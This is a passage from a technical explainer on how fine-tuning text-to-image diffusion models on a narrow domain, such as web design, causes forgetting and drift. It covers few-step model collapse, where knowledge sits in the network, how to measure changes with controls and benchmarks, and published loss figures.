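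These experiments judged only images from the new domain, style or task, so the effect on unrelated prompts is an untested prediction from the formula. With the starting model's no-prompt prediction swapped in, a shift of a in the prompted prediction for a portrait becomes s·a, as in the last row of the table. A swap that improves web pages could therefore make portraits drift further.

### Why fine-tuning can break a few-step model

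Few-step models often run with guidance off because distillation has already built its effect into their weights, so the formula above doesn't apply to them directly. However, ordinary fine-tuning can damage their ability to make a sharp picture in a few steps.

Distillation retrains the network so that a few long steps produce a sharp picture instead of a blurred average. Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss then moves the predictions back towards that average, and a sampler with only four or eight steps can do little to sharpen the result.

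*D-OPSD* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) stresses a related mismatch. Ordinary training always starts from a finished picture mixed with noise, but after its first step, a few-step sampler works from the network's own output. Training therefore changes how the network handles inputs that the sampler doesn't encounter, and disturbs how it handles the ones the sampler does. A model that takes dozens of steps has more chances to correct small errors than a few-step model.

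Jiang and colleagues fully fine-tuned two few-step models on anime pictures, and both lost general ability without getting better at anime. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain what the prompt describes, the eight-step Z-Image-Turbo fell from 0.754 to 0.159 and the four-step FLUX.2-klein fell from 0.816 to 0.111. The pictures were blurry and matched the anime collection less closely than before, with Z-Image-Turbo's FID (lower is better) rising from 48.7 to 82.2.

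After the same kind of anime training, the undistilled version, Z-Image, scored 0.658 on GenEval with 100 runs of the network per image. The comparison doesn't include its score before training, but the result suggests that ordinary forgetting explains only a small part of Z-Image-Turbo's collapse.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their explanation. PSO, a preference-tuning method adapted to few-step models, trains only at the noise levels the sampler uses but still starts from noised training pictures. It scored just 0.248 on GenEval. Their own method, which kept GenEval at 0.717, trains on the latents the sampler produces. Its target is the prediction the same model makes when it is also given the training picture. However, imitating those predictions on a fixed set of pictures also largely protected image quality, so the target matters as well as the latents. This fits the idea that the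 ordinary loss pulls predictions towards a blur.

*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) suggests that heavily distilled models react more strongly to small changes in their weights or latents.

This is a good reason to follow Krea's advice to train an adapter on Krea 2 Raw and then use it on Turbo. Jiang and colleagues tried that approach with other models and small sets of pictures. On Z-Image-Turbo, an image-quality score was 3.61 with the adapter, close to the original 3.51, whereas training the few-step model directly cut it to 2.42. But on FLUX.2-klein the adapter did not carry over well, and an AI judge found no more likeness to the new subject than before training.

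### Where in the network the changes arise

Most recent image models are diffusion transformers, which pass the picture through a stack of similar blocks. Researchers have begun to work out which blocks handle which parts of a prompt. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) first measured how strongly a phrase such as "the Batman" influenced the picture in each block. They then gave the blocks where its influence was strongest a neutral prompt ("a character") and the rest the original. If Batman disappeared from the picture, the selected blocks had been responsible for him.

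The number of blocks that held knowledge of a subject depended on both the model and the subject. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in the model SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, removing famous characters, places and people took fewer blocks than removing animals. The number also varied between artists in PixArt-α, where Picasso's style typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. The same change to a few blocks could therefore damage one subject and spare another.

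*SplitFlux* (2025) found that content and style depend on different blocks of Flux, which has 57. Replacing the prompt in blocks 20 to 29 always changed the content and never the style, while replacing it in blocks 30 to 57 changed the style 95 percent of the time and never the content. Laria and colleagues distinguish semantic drift, in which the model draws one thing as another, from appearance drift, in which colours, textures or composition change but the thing stays recognisable. The *SplitFlux* experiments changed prompts in models that had not been fine-tuned, so they show where a prompt takes effect, but not whether domain training causes semantic drift through the earlier group of blocks and appearance drift through the later one.

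*DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture, before and after training. It ranks the words whose maps differ most. This identifies the affected words but may not show where in the model the change began, since changes in an earlier layer could have altered the maps.

There is stronger evidence that changing the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, is enough to cause drift. In their 2024 experiments, Laria and colleagues tested Custom Diffusion, which trains only part of these layers. The model's ability to recognise foods and aircraft fell about as much as when they trained the whole denoising network with DreamBooth.

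The most relevant experiment for web design concerns lettering. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) found that 3 of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers, with 0.61 percent of its weights, largely determine which words appear in a picture. In Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, a single layer does this.

The team then trained adapters on SDXL with 74,285 pictures containing text, all captioned with the same template. When they adapted every cross-attention layer, lettering improved quickly at first, but after about 20 passes through the data, the images had become much less varied and many no longer matched their prompts. When they adapted only the three lettering layers, the text kept improving and variety hardly changed. Both versions used the same captions, so uniform captions alone can't explain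 these losses. But the three-layer adapter also had far fewer trainable weights, which may have protected the model as much as the choice of layers did.

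## How can a team measure what has changed?

A team can compare the starting model with the domain-trained model by giving both the same prompts. The main difficulty is separating the effect of training from the ordinary variation between one picture and the next.

### Setting up the comparison

To isolate the change in the weights, the team runs the original and fine-tuned models with the same sampler, number of steps, guidance strength, picture size, numerical precision and any expanded prompts. The fine-tuned model may work best at a different guidance strength, so it is also worth comparing each model at its own best settings to see what users will get.

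The test prompts should range from inside the domain to far outside it. For a web-design model, a prompt inside the domain might be for a bakery's home page. Near prompts could be for a poster, a business card or a portrait with empty space beside it, and far prompts for something unrelated to design, such as an oil painting of an old fisherman or a medieval map. Near prompts matter because closely related images changed most in the Stable Diffusion experiments by Laria and colleagues. Some far prompts should contain words that are common in the training captions, such as "portrait", because images generated from those words are the most likely to take on the domain's look.

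The test prompts should also vary in length. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits its 1,000 prompts evenly between short and long ones, because beginners tend to write brief descriptions and professionals detailed ones. The team should keep some prompts back until the end. If it uses every prompt to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, it will favour whichever version happens to do well on those prompts.

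A number called the seed determines a picture's starting noise. With the same prompt, seed and settings, an unchanged model produces the same picture again. Three batches of pictures are enough for most measures. The starting model makes batch A from one set of seeds and batch B from another, and the trained model makes a third batch from B's seeds. Comparing each picture in the third batch with its match in B shows what training did, because both began from the same noise. Comparing A with B is the control, because the same model made both batches and they differ only through noise.

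To interpret the distance between the trained batch and batch A, the team needs to know how far apart A and B are, since both come from the starting model. If identical sets score 0 and the trained batch is 12 from A, a distance of 11 between A and B would mean that nearly all of the 12 is noise. A distance of only 3 would mean that training has changed the pictures. The team uses A for this comparison because the trained batch shares seeds with B, which would make those two sets look more alike than independent sets do. Laria and colleagues used the distance between two batches from the starting model as a lower limit for their distances.

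After scoring, someone should look at the prompts whose scores fell most and the image pairs that differ most. A score doesn't show whether a lawyer's portrait moved to the right by accident or to make room for a headline. A reviewer who doesn't know which model made which picture can judge that fairly. Extreme cases are partly due to chance, so the team should rerun those prompts with new seeds before counting them as losses.

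### How an average hides a loss

Suppose a team tests 500 prompts with one picture each, and the pass rate falls from 84 percent to 82 percent, or from 420 pictures to 410. Very different changes can produce that fall:

| Prompts lost | Prompts gained | Net change | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | −10 | about 0.23 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | about 0.002 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores prompts whose result stayed the same and checks whether the others split evenly between losses and gains:

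χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

With 40 lost and 30 gained, χ² is 100/70, or about 1.4. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 23 percent of the time. With 10 lost and none gained, χ² is 10, and chance would do so only about 0.2 percent of the time.

With 40 lost and 30 gained, the team can't conclude that the model got worse overall or that it is unharmed. Training may have destroyed the ability to draw 40 subjects and improved the lettering in 30 other pictures.

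A single run can't show which of the 40 losses are real. A prompt with a steady 50 percent chance of success will pass with one seed and fail with the next a quarter of the time. If all 500 prompts had an 84 percent chance of passing, an unchanged model would show about 67 losses and 67 gains between two sets of seeds. In practice, some prompts nearly always pass and others nearly always fail, so the true number is lower. The team can estimate it by counting the changes between batches A and B.

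Testing each prompt with several seeds helps a team separate real losses from chance. If a prompt passes with all four seeds before training and with none afterwards, the loss is probably real. A prompt with an unchanged 50 percent chance of passing would show this pattern once in 256 tries, so 500 such prompts would still produce about two false alarms. *ReNO* (2024) and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) both use four images per prompt, a common choice, and average the results. A team looking for losses should instead keep the results for each prompt. It should also treat the prompt as the unit in any significance test, because four images of one fisherman are little evidence about other subjects.

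Gains and losses have cancelled out in language models. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions. On four other tasks, 3.56 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues count the two kinds of change separately because remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. The same applies to image models, since better pictures of lathes don't help a museum that needs a picture of a medieval map.

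Averaging across benchmarks can hide even larger losses. *CFA* (2026) reports 68 training runs on models that answer questions. In 20 of them, the average over all benchmarks rose or fell by less than 5 percent, while the worst benchmark fell by more than 20 percent. One run gained 2.0 percent on average but lost 44.6 percent on its worst benchmark. The paper proposes reporting the average change over the k worst benchmarks, starting with k = 1. *CapTrack* (2026) also found that averages hid losses in language models, and it recommends reporting results separately for each group of abilities.

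The category with the largest fall needs a control as well. Suppose the 500 prompts form 20 categories of 25, and every prompt again has an 84 percent chance of passing. If a team runs an unchanged model on two sets of seeds, the pass rate in that category will typically fall by almost 20 points by chance alone.

### Tests of prompt-following

*GenEval* (2023) uses 553 short prompts to test single objects, pairs of objects, counts, colours, positions and which object has which colour. An object detector finds the objects, and CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures and texts match, identifies the colours. The detector can count people but not their fingers, and it works less well on art because it was trained mainly on photographs. If web training makes a design model draw a requested apple as a flat icon, the detector may miss it, and the apple will be scored as missing when only its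 style has changed.

Leading models now have almost no room left to improve on GenEval. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of GenEval pictures from eight models. With expanded prompts, people judged about 95 to 97 percent of the pictures from the four newest models correct. The automatic score is too low for newer models because its detector has not kept up with them. Without expanded prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4 automatically and 93.1 with human judges, whereas the two scores differed by about 3 points or less for models older than the benchmark. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct.

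A saturated test can still detect severe damage, such as the collapse of few-step models after anime training. But it is poor at detecting the loss of rare or difficult abilities because it has no prompts for them.

GenEval 2 is harder. Its 800 prompts combine three to ten elements, each of which is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation such as "behind". A vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) answers one question per element. If Pᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct answer for element i, the scoring method, Soft-TIFA, can average N elements in two ways:

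arithmetic mean = (P₁ + … + P_N) / N

geometric mean = (P₁ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

If three elements of a picture have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of being right, the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean better reflects whether the whole picture is right, because one low probability lowers it sharply.

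DPG-Bench uses 1,065 long prompts to test only whether a picture matches its prompt. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report by an open model's developers, does not use DPG-Bench or GenEval as a main test because both differ too much from human preferences. It reports DPG-Bench scores of 88.3 for the older Qwen-Image and 86.0 for GPT-Image-2, although GPT-Image-2 came first of 18 models on Qwen-Image-Bench. *DynEval* (2026) scores both image quality and prompt-following because existing automatic tests often miss failures in one or the other.

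*OneIG-Bench* (2025) is broader, with 1,120 English prompts and separate scores for prompt-following, text, reasoning, style and diversity. The overall score is the mean of the five. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists Qwen-Image at 0.197 for diversity and 0.539 overall. If domain training halved that diversity score, the overall score would fall by only 0.02, and a gain of 0.1 in text would offset that. A team should look at all five scores because the mean can hide such a loss.

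### Tests of text and design

OneIG's text score has a similar weakness. It combines ED, the average number of character edits needed to correct the text in a picture; CR, the share of pictures with perfect text; and WAC, the share of correct words:

text score = 1 − min(ED, 100) × (1 − CR) × (1 − WAC) / 100

Because the text score multiplies the errors, moderate damage barely lowers it. For example, if training doubles ED from 10 to 20 and lowers CR from 70 to 50 percent and WAC from 90 to 80 percent, the score falls only from 0.997 to 0.980.

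LongText-Bench tests long passages of text, and CVTG-2K tests several separate pieces of text in one picture. A model can do well on both and still misalign every column. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *BizGenEval*, test layout together with text, attributes such as colour and number, and knowledge of the subject. Their 400 prompts cover web pages, slides, charts, posters and scientific figures, and each comes with ten easy and ten hard yes-or-no questions. The score for each group of ten is

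score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × errors)

In BizGenEval, five errors on a prompt bring the score to zero, so the score doesn't change if training raises the number of errors from five to nine. This matters most for open-weights models, many of which already score close to zero on the hard questions. A team looking for losses should compare the raw answers or use the easy questions.

*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 600 infographics with 5,259 questions, about nine each. It reports the share of questions passed and the share of infographics that pass every question. Nano Banana Pro, the best of the ten models tested, passed 90 percent of the questions but got only 49 percent of the infographics entirely right. If errors were independent across nine questions, that share would be about 39 percent, so the errors cluster in certain infographics. The share of infographics that pass every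 question is the stricter measure. It suits finished infographics, where one wrong bar can mislead readers, but it can't show further damage to an infographic that already had a fault.

The benchmarks differ greatly in how much room they leave for measuring change:

| Benchmark | Published results | Use for measuring change |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | About 95–97% by human judgement for four recent models | Saturated; still reveals severe damage |
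| DPG-Bench | 84.8–89.8 for five models, July 2026 | Scores bunched; order differs from human preference |
| OneIG-Bench, English | 0.533–0.546 for three models, March 2026 | Overall scores bunched; separate scores more useful |
| GenEval 2 | At most 35.8% of prompts fully correct by human judgement, December 2025 | Ample room |
| BizGenEval, hard questions | Best model 76.7; Qwen-Image-2512 6.3, March 2026 | Room at the top; many open models near zero |
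| IGenBench, whole infographics | Best model 49%, January 2026 | Ample room, but open models may start low |

### Measures of how far the pictures moved

Benchmarks cover only what their questions ask about. Direct comparisons of pictures can reveal changes that nobody thought to test.

A team can use CLIP to compare the pictures that the original and fine-tuned models make from the same prompt and seed. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 if the pictures are identical and lower if their contents differ. Laria and colleagues did this for 10,000 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users and plotted all the similarities, which makes a small group of badly changed prompts visible. A team can also measure the similarity between two pictures that the original model makes from the same prompt with different seeds. If the fine-tuned model's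 picture is no closer to the original model's than those two are to each other, training has changed it about as much as a new seed would.

Low CLIP similarity shows that a picture changed, but not that it got worse. CLIP also misses small details. Many versions shrink pictures to 224 pixels across, which reduces 16-pixel type on a page 1,440 pixels wide to about 2.5 pixels. Garbled body text may therefore leave the similarity almost unchanged.

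FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of pictures instead of pairs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers. If μ is the average list for a set and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID tends to come out too high with few pictures. KID (Kernel Inception Distance) avoids that bias by averaging similarities k between pictures:

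KID = average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 × average k between the sets

Developers usually calculate both against real photographs. Laria and colleagues measured drift against the starting model's pictures instead, because fine-tuning can make a model's pictures more like the photographs but less like the ones it made before.

A distance between two sets of pictures can miss gross mistakes. If a trained model drew dogs for every cat prompt and cats for every dog prompt, the full set of pictures would hardly change. Calculating the distance separately for each prompt exposes the swap but needs many pictures; Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 per prompt.

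They also devised the Color Drift Index (CDI) for changes in colour:

CDI(A, B) = W_p(p_A, p_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the distributions of pixel colours in two sets of pictures, plotted on the CIE chromaticity diagram, a standard map of visible colours. W_p is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far colours would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every pixel moved 0.02 units in the same direction, the CDI would be 0.02. The diagram leaves out brightness, so black, grey and white backgrounds are hard to tell apart on it. The CDI could therefore miss unrequested dark backgrounds like those SenseTime had to suppress, which a separate comparison of brightness would catch.

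Variety requires several pictures of each prompt. OneIG-Bench takes every pair among the m pictures for a prompt, measures their similarity with DreamSim, a model of visual similarity, and calculates

diversity = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

The diversity score is then averaged over prompts. A higher score isn't always better. In the *Nucleus-Image* results, Janus-Pro scores 0.365 for diversity and Qwen-Image 0.197, but Janus-Pro scores 0.553 for prompt-following and Qwen-Image 0.882. Pictures that ignore the prompt in different ways also count as varied, so a team should measure variety only among pictures that follow the prompt. It should also check what varies, since twenty pictures of the same young woman from different angles could score well.

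### The diffusion classifier

All the measures above depend on generated pictures. The diffusion classifier tests whether the model still connects words with the right things, and it uses real photographs. The team adds noise to a photograph x, asks the network to predict the noise with each possible label cᵢ as the prompt, and calculates the average error:

Dᵢ = E ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, cᵢ) ‖²

Here ε is the added noise, x_t the noisy picture and ε_θ the network's prediction, and E averages over noise draws and noise levels. The errors become probabilities for the labels:

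p(cᵢ | x) = exp(−Dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Dⱼ)

The label with the smallest error is the model's answer. If a photograph of a vacuum cleaner gave the smallest error with "vacuum cleaner" before training and with "microwave" afterwards, the change is evidence of semantic drift. Rectified-flow models such as Krea 2 predict a velocity, so the natural equivalent is to measure the error in that velocity.

Laria and colleagues report the drop in average accuracy and the largest drop for any one class. The classifier needs a fixed list of labels, and a model can recognise something it draws badly. Lucky guesses can also make a model seem to forget things it never knew. Two classifiers that choose at random between two labels would show 25 percent "forgetting", because the first is right and the second wrong a quarter of the time. In their tests of language models, Harmon and colleagues subtract the amount of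 forgetting expected from guessing.

### People and AI models as judges

People notice faults that automatic measures miss, but human evaluations need careful design. For *Alchemist* (2025), trained assessors compared pairs of pictures, and the majority of three decided each comparison. They judged prompt-following, beauty, richness of detail and defects separately. Separate judgments help with a design model because it may produce prettier pictures that match their prompts less well. A survey in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found problems with reliability and transparency in earlier human evaluations, so a team should publish its instructions and how often its assessors agreed. A team also needs many votes to detect a small difference. For example, it takes about 400 independent comparisons to tell a 55 percent preference from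 an even split.

Arena ratings, such as those from Artificial Analysis, use far more votes but are a weak test of forgetting. Suppose a model wins half of its comparisons, then after training loses every comparison on subjects that make up 5 percent of prompts. Its share of wins falls from 50 to 47.5 percent, a drop of only about 17 Elo points. Voters also see one picture from each model at a time, so they won't notice if a model keeps drawing the same face. Specialised arenas are no better. The Design Tools' *DesignArena* (2026) describes a ranking with more than 30,000 blind comparisons, but these concern design, where a model fine-tuned for design should do well.

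The starting model is often missing from public arenas, so a team may have to run its own arena. The Boogu-Image team ran one with more than 1,000 prompts, which a language model wrote in the roles of different users. The team warns in its model card (Boogu, 2026) that even arena-style tests don't measure knowledge of the world well. A voter who has never seen a landmark can't tell whether the picture shows the right one.

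Vision-language models can judge thousands of pictures cheaply, but they make more mistakes than people. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), the benchmark's offline judge agreed with the human consensus on 83 percent of 1,200 judgements, whereas individual annotators agreed on about 95 percent. If the judge makes the same mistakes with the original and fine-tuned models, real differences between them mostly look smaller than they are. It is a bigger problem if fine-tuning changes the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge is less used to the fine-tuned model's style, it might wrongly fail 10 percent of correct pictures before fine-tuning and 15 percent afterwards. A model that gets 84 percent of its pictures right both times would then seem to have lost about 4 points.

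Judges also go out of date. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen vision-language models as judges. When each judge assessed the whole prompt at once, its verdicts matched people's well for image models older than itself and less well for newer ones. Assessing one element of the prompt at a time reduced the problem. Li and colleagues trained the judge for Qwen-Image-Bench on labels from 80 professional annotators, and its ranking of models correlates strongly with experts' rankings (0.92, where 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the judge can compare models, but it doesn't show that the judge is right about any particular picture.

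*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* adds an independent judge from another model family to answer the same questions. It also uses four yes-or-no questions to check for visual habits that weren't in the prompt. A web-design team could use similar questions to check portraits for an unrequested headline, button or blank margin, and compare how often each appears in pictures from the original and trained models. People should check a sample of the judge's answers for both models, since the judge may be less reliable on the trained model's pictures.

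## How much general ability is lost?

Some of the most detailed measurements come from very small training runs on an older model. In 2024, Laria and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion ten subjects from about five pictures each: a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bicycle and a car. They trained a separate copy of the model on each subject. They ran the experiment twice, once with DreamBooth and once with Custom Diffusion, which changes far fewer weights.

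To guard against language drift, both methods mix in general pictures of the same kind of thing, such as other dogs. The team then used the copies as diffusion classifiers on seven collections of photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs labelled correctly, averaged over the ten copies. The last column gives the largest fall for any single class, in percentage points.

| Photographs | Starting model | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, no safeguard | Custom Diffusion | Worst class, DreamBooth |
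|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.6 | 75.9 | 69.9 | 80.0 | −32.4 |
| STL10 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 91.4 | −18.6 |
| Flowers | 50.0 | 46.6 | 43.2 | 47.7 | −64.0 |
| Pets | 86.9 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 83.5 | −36.4 |
| ObjectNet | 28.5 | 25.3 | 21.5 | 25.8 | −56.0 |
| Food | 71.1 | 65.5 | 61.5 | 65.3 | −56.0 |
| Aircraft | 23.4 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 19.4 | −58.0 |

DreamBooth lowered accuracy on all seven collections, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Without the safeguard, most of the losses were about twice as large. Ordinary domain training has no such safeguard unless the team adds one.

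The loss varied greatly with the subject. On CIFAR10, the standard deviation across the ten DreamBooth copies was 5.8 points, as large as the average loss, so if a team trains only one model, it could lose far more or far less than average.

The losses for single classes were much larger. The score for one kind of flower fell by 64 points, and some copies misclassified vacuum cleaners as microwaves, drills or laptops. Chance probably explains part of these extremes, because several collections have about a hundred classes and the table shows the worst. But even in CIFAR10, which has only ten classes, one class fell by 32 points.

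DreamBooth training also changed the model's pictures of everyday subjects. The team generated 1,000 pictures for each of 18 prompts, such as a face, a car or a forest. The average Color Drift Index between pictures from before and after training was 0.56, compared with 0.11 between two batches from the starting model. The average KID, which also responds to texture, was 1.41, compared with 0.01 between the two batches. Pedestrians changed most, with a KID of 3.22, and close-ups of people in a city changed least, at 0.58. The background colour of the training pictures also affected the colours in pictures of unrelated things.

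After fine-tuning, most pictures generated from 10,000 unrelated user prompts changed somewhat, and a minority no longer matched the prompt. Pictures of things closely related to the subject a model was fine-tuned on changed more.

However, rounding the starting model's weights to save memory, without any training, changed the pictures by a similar amount. Laria and colleagues interpret this as forgetting too, but harmless changes also affect CLIP similarity, so the classification results are better evidence of lost ability.

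### Subjects taught one after another

A model trained on web pages and later on posters may lose some of what it learned about web pages. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* measured this kind of loss in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned a dog, a toy, a cat, a backpack and a plush toy in that order. Training changed only the denoising network, for up to 800 steps per subject, and the baseline had no protection against forgetting.

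Immediately after the model learned each of the first four subjects, its pictures of that subject scored about 79 percent on average for similarity to the training photographs. After the model learned the fifth subject, the average for those four was about 63 percent. A picture of the wrong thing still scores around 60 percent on this measure, so the loss of 16 points was nearly total, and by then the model often drew a different subject. The backpack had the lowest score, 61 percent, although the model had learned only one subject after it. When the model learned all five subjects together, the average loss was 0.3 points.

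Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, ran a longer test on four newer models that can both draw pictures and answer questions about them. Each model learned 19 subjects in turn, using six to ten pictures of each. By the end, an automatic score for how well pictures of the first subject matched their description had fallen by 84 to 90 percent in every model. BAGEL, which generates pictures by rectified flow, could still make plausible pictures, but of the wrong subject. Its matching score fell from 0.81 to 0.09, while its picture quality fell less, from 0.86 to 0.49.

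Both experiments measure the loss of things that fine-tuning had added, not of the models' original abilities. Wang and colleagues conclude that the general ability to make pictures is much less easily lost. After training on question-answering and captioning tasks, scores for that ability fell by 5.8 points in Chameleon, about one point in OmniDiffusion and almost nothing in Janus-Pro and BAGEL. These figures don't measure how much learning 19 new subjects affected other pictures.

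The team concludes more broadly that models forget their most recent training first. If that also applies to ordinary image models, web-design training could damage the polish a released model gained from preference tuning before it damages the model's knowledge of what objects such as lighthouses look like.

### Newer models and larger datasets

Laria and colleagues also applied DreamBooth to three newer models, all diffusion transformers: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [dev] and Sana. Fine-tuning changed the pictures these models made from user prompts about as much as it changed those from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

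*Exploring the AI Obedience* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter for Qwen-Image in an extremely narrow domain, filling the whole picture with exact colours given as codes. After 3,000 steps of 32 pictures each, the model did worse on every type of GenEval prompt. The team calls the drop significant but shows it only in a chart. The error for single colours fell from 0.083 to 0.048 in one table but only to 0.079 in another, so the benefit was small or uncertain. The training pictures contained no objects and were only 384 pixels wide, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for web pages.

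In *T2I-ConBench*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two datasets closer in size to those of a small design project, one with 2,513 pictures of nature and one with about 4,200 pictures of human poses and of people with animals. They chose subjects that the starting model drew badly, such as squid and crossed arms, generated the training pictures with FLUX and removed most of the pictures by hand. They checked general ability by measuring FID against a standard set of photographs and testing prompts that combine several objects. They report that plain post-training makes models forget what they learned in pretraining. None of the ten training methods they compared was best at everything.

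FID is hard to interpret in such a test because training on FLUX's pictures could make a model's output less like real photographs even if the model can still draw every subject it could before. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) also found worse FID after fine-tuning and attributed it to a change in style. After training, FID was around 70 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 55 for the larger SDXL, which the paper cites as evidence that larger models are more robust. But SDXL's FID may also have been lower before training, which could explain the difference.

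The type of adapter also affects how much a model loses. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six types in language models and in FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, a recent image model that they taught to draw particular objects. Adapters with similar scores on the new task could differ in how much of the starting model's behaviour they preserved. The team also reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods and found that only nine clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival. Given how much Laria's ten copies varied, comparing one run of each method provides weak evidence.

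### When general scores hold steady or rise

Post-training can also improve general scores. *PromptEcho* (2026) used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a vision-language model, to make Z-Image follow prompts more closely. The model's score on DPG-Bench rose from 86.90 to 87.92, although the training did not target that benchmark. Because the training was for a general skill, this result does not show that training on a single domain preserves general ability.

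DISCO, a method from *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to make the people that FLUX-dev draws look less alike. After this training, the model's average on GenEval 2 rose from 24.6 to 27.6. Its score for actions, such as one thing chasing another, rose from 19.0 to 27.2, while its score for attributes fell from 67.2 to 66.9. Counting improved from 53.9 to 58.7, but the model had partly trained for this, since the rewards covered the number of people as well as general human preference. The improvement in actions is better evidence that the training helped beyond its original aim.

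Fine-tuning can improve some abilities while weakening others. In *APT* (2026), reinforcement learning improved prompt-following, text rendering and reasoning on OneIG-Bench but made the images much less varied. The overall score sometimes fell below the starting model's, even though most of the abilities that users would test had improved.

A rising GenEval score can also mislead. *i1* (2026) warns that many developers fine-tune on the BLIP3o-60K dataset, which earlier work found raises GenEval scores significantly without improving other benchmarks. A team that adds this dataset to its web-page training data could see GenEval rise while other abilities decline.

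### Models that also interpret images

Training a model to generate images can make it worse at answering questions about images. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, learning to generate new subjects lowered scores on understanding tasks by an average of 3.6 points for Chameleon and 2.4 points for OmniDiffusion. Both models use the same weights for generating and understanding images. Janus-Pro also shares its main network between the two tasks, but its scores barely fell. BAGEL's scores didn't fall, because training changed only weights that it uses for generating images.

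Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, also found Janus-Pro resilient at first. They trained an adapter on 1,141 anime pictures, with a penalty for departing from the starting model's image predictions. The adapter learned the style, and scores for language, general knowledge and image understanding changed by no more than the tests' normal error. These scores don't measure whether the model could still draw other things. On a fixed set of prompts, the anime adapter moved the model's pictures about ten times as far from the starting model's as adapters trained only on text did.

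The resilience disappeared when the anime training followed another round of training. In one sequence, the model trained on medical abstracts, then anime, then Welsh text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Stage | Perplexity on general text | General knowledge (%) | Questions about objects in images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.7 | 48.1 | 87.5 |
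| After medical abstracts | 11.9 | 48.1 | 86.8 |
| After anime pictures | 1,950 | 44.0 | 81.9 |
| After Welsh text | 12.4 | 46.5 | 87.3 |

In another sequence, with Welsh before anime and medical abstracts last, perplexity rose to 230 after the anime stage. Colasurdo and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which covered only images during that stage and so did not constrain the text predictions. Training on the same anime pictures did not harm the original model, so a team that starts from someone else's fine-tuned model can't rely on tests of the original.

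The scores recovered when the model trained on text again, which suggests that it still had the knowledge. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Janus-Pro on image captions. Its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, dropped from 84.8 to 17.5 and then recovered almost completely during later tasks. They suspect that caption training had made the model worse at following instructions. A sudden drop in a test score may therefore be easier to reverse than it looks.

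Neither team tested image editing, which models such as Qwen-Image-2.1 also offer.

### Do results from five pictures apply to a million?

Laria and colleagues argue that if five pictures can cause this much damage, larger adaptations probably will too. Their argument is reasonable because a longer training run can change the weights more, and its loss still doesn't measure performance on pictures outside the domain. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), small language models forgot more of their original data the longer they trained on new data. The T2I-ConBench findings also suggest that a few thousand pictures are not enough to prevent forgetting.

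But the number of pictures is a poor guide to the amount of training. If a model trains on five pictures, one at a time, for 800 steps, it uses each picture 160 times. One pass through a million web pages in batches of 1,000 takes 1,000 steps, only a quarter more, although the dataset is 200,000 times as large.

Training a model repeatedly on the same five pictures encourages it to memorise them. A million web pages have less in common, so training on them is more likely to change how the model handles layout than how it draws any particular face. The photographs on those pages also give the model some practice at drawing other things. Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation for why their models forgot individual subjects more than question-answering tasks: the models learned each subject from a handful of pictures, but each task from a large dataset. The comparison is imperfect because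 drawing and answering questions also differ in other ways.

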